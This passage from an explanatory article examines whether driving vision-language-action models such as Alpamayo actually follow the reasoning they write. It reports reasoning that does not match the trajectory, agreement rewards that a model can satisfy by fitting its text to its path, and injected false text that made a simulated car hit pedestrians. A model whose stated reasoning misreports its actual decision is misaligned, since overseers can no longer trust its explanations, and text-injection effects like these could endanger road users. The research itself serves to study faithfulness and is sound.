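The concepts also describe kinds of situation, not the consequences of an action. The list has no entry like "this path would hit the van", and the reward measures resemblance to human driving. The activations may well contain forecasts, since the network that encodes the scene first learned to predict traffic, but the concept list has no names for them. If the braking rule from the beginning and the planner that computes the whole stop each had a wrapper like this, both could show "approaching stop line". The preprint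 acknowledges a related limit. CW-Net can show that a scene resembles earlier ones with a stopped vehicle, but not why the network treated them as similar.

Concepts could describe more in a planner that searches through possible futures. *TreeIRL* (2025), a later planner of this kind, combines inverse reinforcement learning with tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions. Concepts attached to the branches could name predicted outcomes, such as a near miss.

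Kenny and colleagues expect their method to work for end-to-end networks too, though they have not tested it on one. It should suit networks that score many candidate trajectories, such as GTRS. It would be much harder to apply to a network that outputs a single trajectory, because the final layer would have to produce the whole path from about ten concept values. Two junctions with the same correct concept values would then get exactly the same path, even if one road curved more sharply, unless the network's predicted values also encoded the difference in curvature.

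## Do written explanations report the plan the car follows?

CW-Net can show a driver only the eight or ten concepts on its list. A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs the car's trajectory and can also generate ordinary sentences about the scene and what the car should do next. Developers usually build one by taking a language model that accepts images and training it to drive. The text often reads like a plan, but whether the car follows it depends on how the model connects the text and the trajectory.

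### Before the path, after it or on request

A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so an explanation can influence the trajectory only if the model writes it first. An explanation written afterwards may still describe the trajectory correctly. The same applies to explanations given on request, such as those Tesla says its network can give, if the car has already chosen its path.

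Wayve's LINGO models are an early example. LINGO-1 (2023) commented on driving and answered questions about it, and LINGO-2 (2024) also drove the car.

*Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides explanations into two kinds. "Declarative" explanations justify the car's behaviour without using anything computed inside the driving network, while "aligned" ones draw on the network's intermediate outputs. If the network misses a pedestrian and brakes for a parked van, a declarative system that sees the same video might attribute the braking to the pedestrian, because that is why a human driver would brake. Hint-AD makes this mistake less likely by building its captions from the driving network's own outputs. Much like a probe, such a caption can show what the network contains, but editing the caption would not change how the car drives.

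*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, ten of them built for driving, on what caused the car's behaviour and how it would change if the scene were different. The best model got 70.6% right. Models that answered better did not predict better trajectories for the altered scenes, though a moderate relationship would be easy to miss with so few models.

### What Alpamayo-R1 writes

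NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that writes its reasoning before the trajectory. Each training text links a driving decision to its causes. The decision includes at most one of seven options for speed, such as yielding, and at most one of eight for position, such as changing lane. The causes can be anything relevant, but they must be visible in the two seconds before the decision. Some earlier datasets explained a manoeuvre by something that had not happened yet.

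NVIDIA collected 700,000 such examples. It aims to have people write or check about 10% of the texts, and language models such as GPT-5 write the rest. Both the people and the models are given what the car did over the next six seconds before they name its decision. The texts are therefore observers' reconstructions of why a driver acted. A network trained to imitate these texts learns to write what a well-informed observer would write, and this may or may not match what determines the network's own trajectory.

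### From the text to a trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 produces its output in four steps, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found the same order in the code that NVIDIA released:

1. The language model reads the camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes the reasoning. Forty tokens take 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the whole process needs.
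3. A separate decoder starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second.
4. Equations of motion turn these values into positions.

In the third step, the decoder repeatedly applies this update, where *a* stands for the accelerations and curvatures, and *v* is the correction the decoder has learned to make:

*a* ← *a* + 0.1 × *v*(*a*, images and motion, reasoning)

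According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the decoder can attend to everything the language model has stored at the matching layer. The decoder therefore receives the images as well as the text. The written reasoning is linked to the decoder's output, but the decoder can bypass it.

Training with reasoning improved the driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six trajectories had an average error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a version trained without the text. In 75 simulated scenes, the car left the road 11% of the time instead of 17%. However, this doesn't show that the decoder uses the words, because training on text could help in the same way that PARA-Drive's side branches helped its planner, by shaping shared features. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional"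 if it improves the driving and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action, and reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

### Rewarding agreement

After learning from the examples, the model still often wrote text that didn't match its trajectory. In one scene, the text described the car stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the trajectory stopped partway and never resumed.

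NVIDIA addressed this with reinforcement learning. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and uses fixed rules to compare them with the behaviour described in the text. The output scores 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Text that the software can't interpret also scores 0. These are the results for a small version with half a billion weights:

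| Training | Agreement (0–1) | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Trajectory error (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| + reward for reasoning | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| + reward for agreement | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| + reward for safety | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made the texts much better, but they agreed less with the driving. Another language model scored quality by comparing each text with a reference text, so the network could improve its score without driving differently.

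The agreement reward fixed that, but a network can get the same agreement score either by learning to make its trajectory follow the text or by learning to write text that fits the trajectory it would have produced anyway.

### "Yield to the pedestrian"

Suppose the car is approaching the junction at 15 m/s and the pedestrian steps onto a crossing just beyond the stop line, 45 metres ahead. The model outputs "Yield to the pedestrian", but its trajectory puts the car 15, 30 and 45 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. The car isn't slowing, so the agreement score is 0. The network detected the pedestrian and mentioned her in the text, but the text does not report the plan the car is following.

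Some mismatches are less serious. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that Alpamayo often kept writing that the car should slow down after it had already slowed to a crawl.

Now suppose the trajectory does yield, reaching 33.75 metres after three seconds. The score is 1, but the sight of the pedestrian could have produced both the text and the braking independently. To find out, researchers have to change the text and leave the images alone:

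| Text given to the decoder | Position after 3 s if the path depends on the text | Position after 3 s if it depends only on the images |
|---|---|---|
| "Yield to the pedestrian" | 33.75 m | 33.75 m |
| "The road is clear, keep your speed" | 45 m | 33.75 m |

An agreement score uses only the first row, where the two networks are identical, so both get the same score. More generally, Foutter and colleagues call agreement necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

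### Deleting and rewriting the reasoning

An early study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), trained driving models with and without reasoning. Their planning scores barely changed without the reasoning, but fell a lot without the car's own motion and the navigation input. The study proposes that reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't guide the planning. But comparing separately trained models can't show whether a given model uses the text it has written.

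Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) instead edited the text of trained models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the text, had a language model replace the decision with a different one, negated the decision with a fixed template, or inserted a decision from another scene. Any change in wording might shift the trajectory, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. The table gives the average shift in metres after this subtraction, next to the shift from blanking all the cameras. The results for ORION come from a different set of scenes.

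| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's output changed more when its text was deleted than when the text gave the wrong decision, so it seems to depend more on having some text than on the text being right. In contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed its trajectory barely more than paraphrasing it did, but a text with the wrong decision moved the trajectory by about half a metre. The images probably already supply most of what a correct text would add, much as DriveInsight's camera and lidar features could make up for its missing obstacle list. A study that only deleted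 the text would therefore have missed its influence on Alpamayo's trajectory.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are only weakly coupled, because the largest effect of rewriting the text was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh standard, since blanking the cameras removes the road, the lanes and all the traffic, whereas changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move a car by only a metre or so. The figures also measure how far the trajectory moved, not whether it moved the way the new text described.

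### Text that stops the car, and text that doesn't

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested whether changing the written reasoning shifts the plan in the direction the text implies. They put Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road in the CARLA simulator and replaced its reasoning. Text about a pedestrian moved the car's planned position at two seconds back by 0.35 metres, and text about a stopped car moved it back by 0.39 metres. Text calling for acceleration moved it forward by 0.08 metres. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text, which changed nothing. When they inserted the stopped-car text at every step of a closed-loop drive, the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

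They call this influence strong, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, but the measurements differ less than these descriptions suggest. In both studies, a false text shifts a single planned trajectory by a fraction of a metre, and the large effect appears only when the shifts accumulate.

The effects were three to five times weaker on Alpamayo-R1 than on Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA (2026) released in March. The released version of R1 was trained without reinforcement learning, unlike Alpamayo 1.5, which suggests that rewarding agreement between the text and the trajectory makes the trajectory depend more on the text. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

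Next, Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on the road and told the model that the road was clear. Without the false text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. A written mistake can therefore override what the cameras show, at least when the obstacle is small. CARLA's images differ from the real roads Alpamayo was trained on, so the model may rely on its text more than usual there. Nguyen and colleagues treat the effect sizes as upper limits.

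ORION had the highest agreement in this study, but its text affected its trajectory through something other than its meaning. One text associated with braking shortened the planned distance at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it at 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres on average. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres, almost twice as much as the original text.

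### When the text and the trajectory part ways

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs in which the text mentioned a move to the left or right. The trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's text and trajectory therefore agreed far more often, even though its trajectory depended less on what the text meant. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the trajectory. The test may also understate Alpamayo's agreement, because its texts often describe small nudges within a lane. On a right-hand bend, a car that nudges left will still end up to the right of where it started.

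*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation close to the worked example in real camera images. It inserts pedestrians and stationary cars exactly where the recorded car would be half a second to two seconds later, and changes nothing else in each image except to add the object's shadow. Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 recognised the inserted pedestrians in their text but mostly failed to avoid them. Even in the most favourable case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories were unsafe. When the model failed to avoid a collision, it often still slowed down first, which reduced the average impact speed by up to 10 km/h.

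A larger model doesn't necessarily do better. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, as the latest version. The company's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes it as three times the size of its predecessors. In the test with the standing pedestrian, seeing her raised the share of safe trajectories by 36 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 but only 16 for Alpamayo 2.

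Theodoridis and colleagues also retrained ReCogDrive, another VLA that had barely reacted. They changed only the part that produces the trajectory, and the model learned to brake hard, even for kinds of objects that were not in the retraining data. The earlier layers must already have contained enough information about the hazard, but the model had not been using it to drive.

### Training a model to use its words

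SimLingo also writes a commentary before its trajectory. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it in the CARLA simulator to copy a rule-based driving program. They wrote the training explanations from the program's own logic, including which vehicle it was following. Unlike NVIDIA's labels, these explanations give the actual reasons for the driving that the model copies.

Even so, the model could predict the right trajectory from the image without using the words. Renz and colleagues therefore paired the same scene with different instructions, such as changing lane, speeding up or driving towards a traffic cone, and simulated a trajectory for each. These pairings make up half the training examples. Since the image is identical, only the instruction shows which trajectory is correct. Some instructions are dangerous, and the model learns to follow or refuse them depending on a flag in the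 prompt. This training strongly favours using the instructions the model is given, but the model might still make little use of its own commentary.

Foutter and colleagues tried to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. For 200 scenes, they had an annotator compare the texts Alpamayo wrote before and after reinforcement learning. Trajectories often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a critic to check whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the trajectory fits both the decision and the justification. Rewarding the model for passing these checks made it 1.6 times as responsive to unusual altered scenes as an existing model. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its trajectory without using the text.

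*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) comes closest to planning in words. Its model outputs proposed actions for the next few seconds as text, reasons about whether they are safe, and revises them before producing the trajectory. This improved trajectory accuracy by up to 17.6% and safety measures by 20.5%. If the trajectory follows the revised actions, the model is using text to state, evaluate and change a plan before acting, as decision-time planning requires. Researchers could test this by replacing the revised actions with the original ones and checking whether the trajectory changes back.
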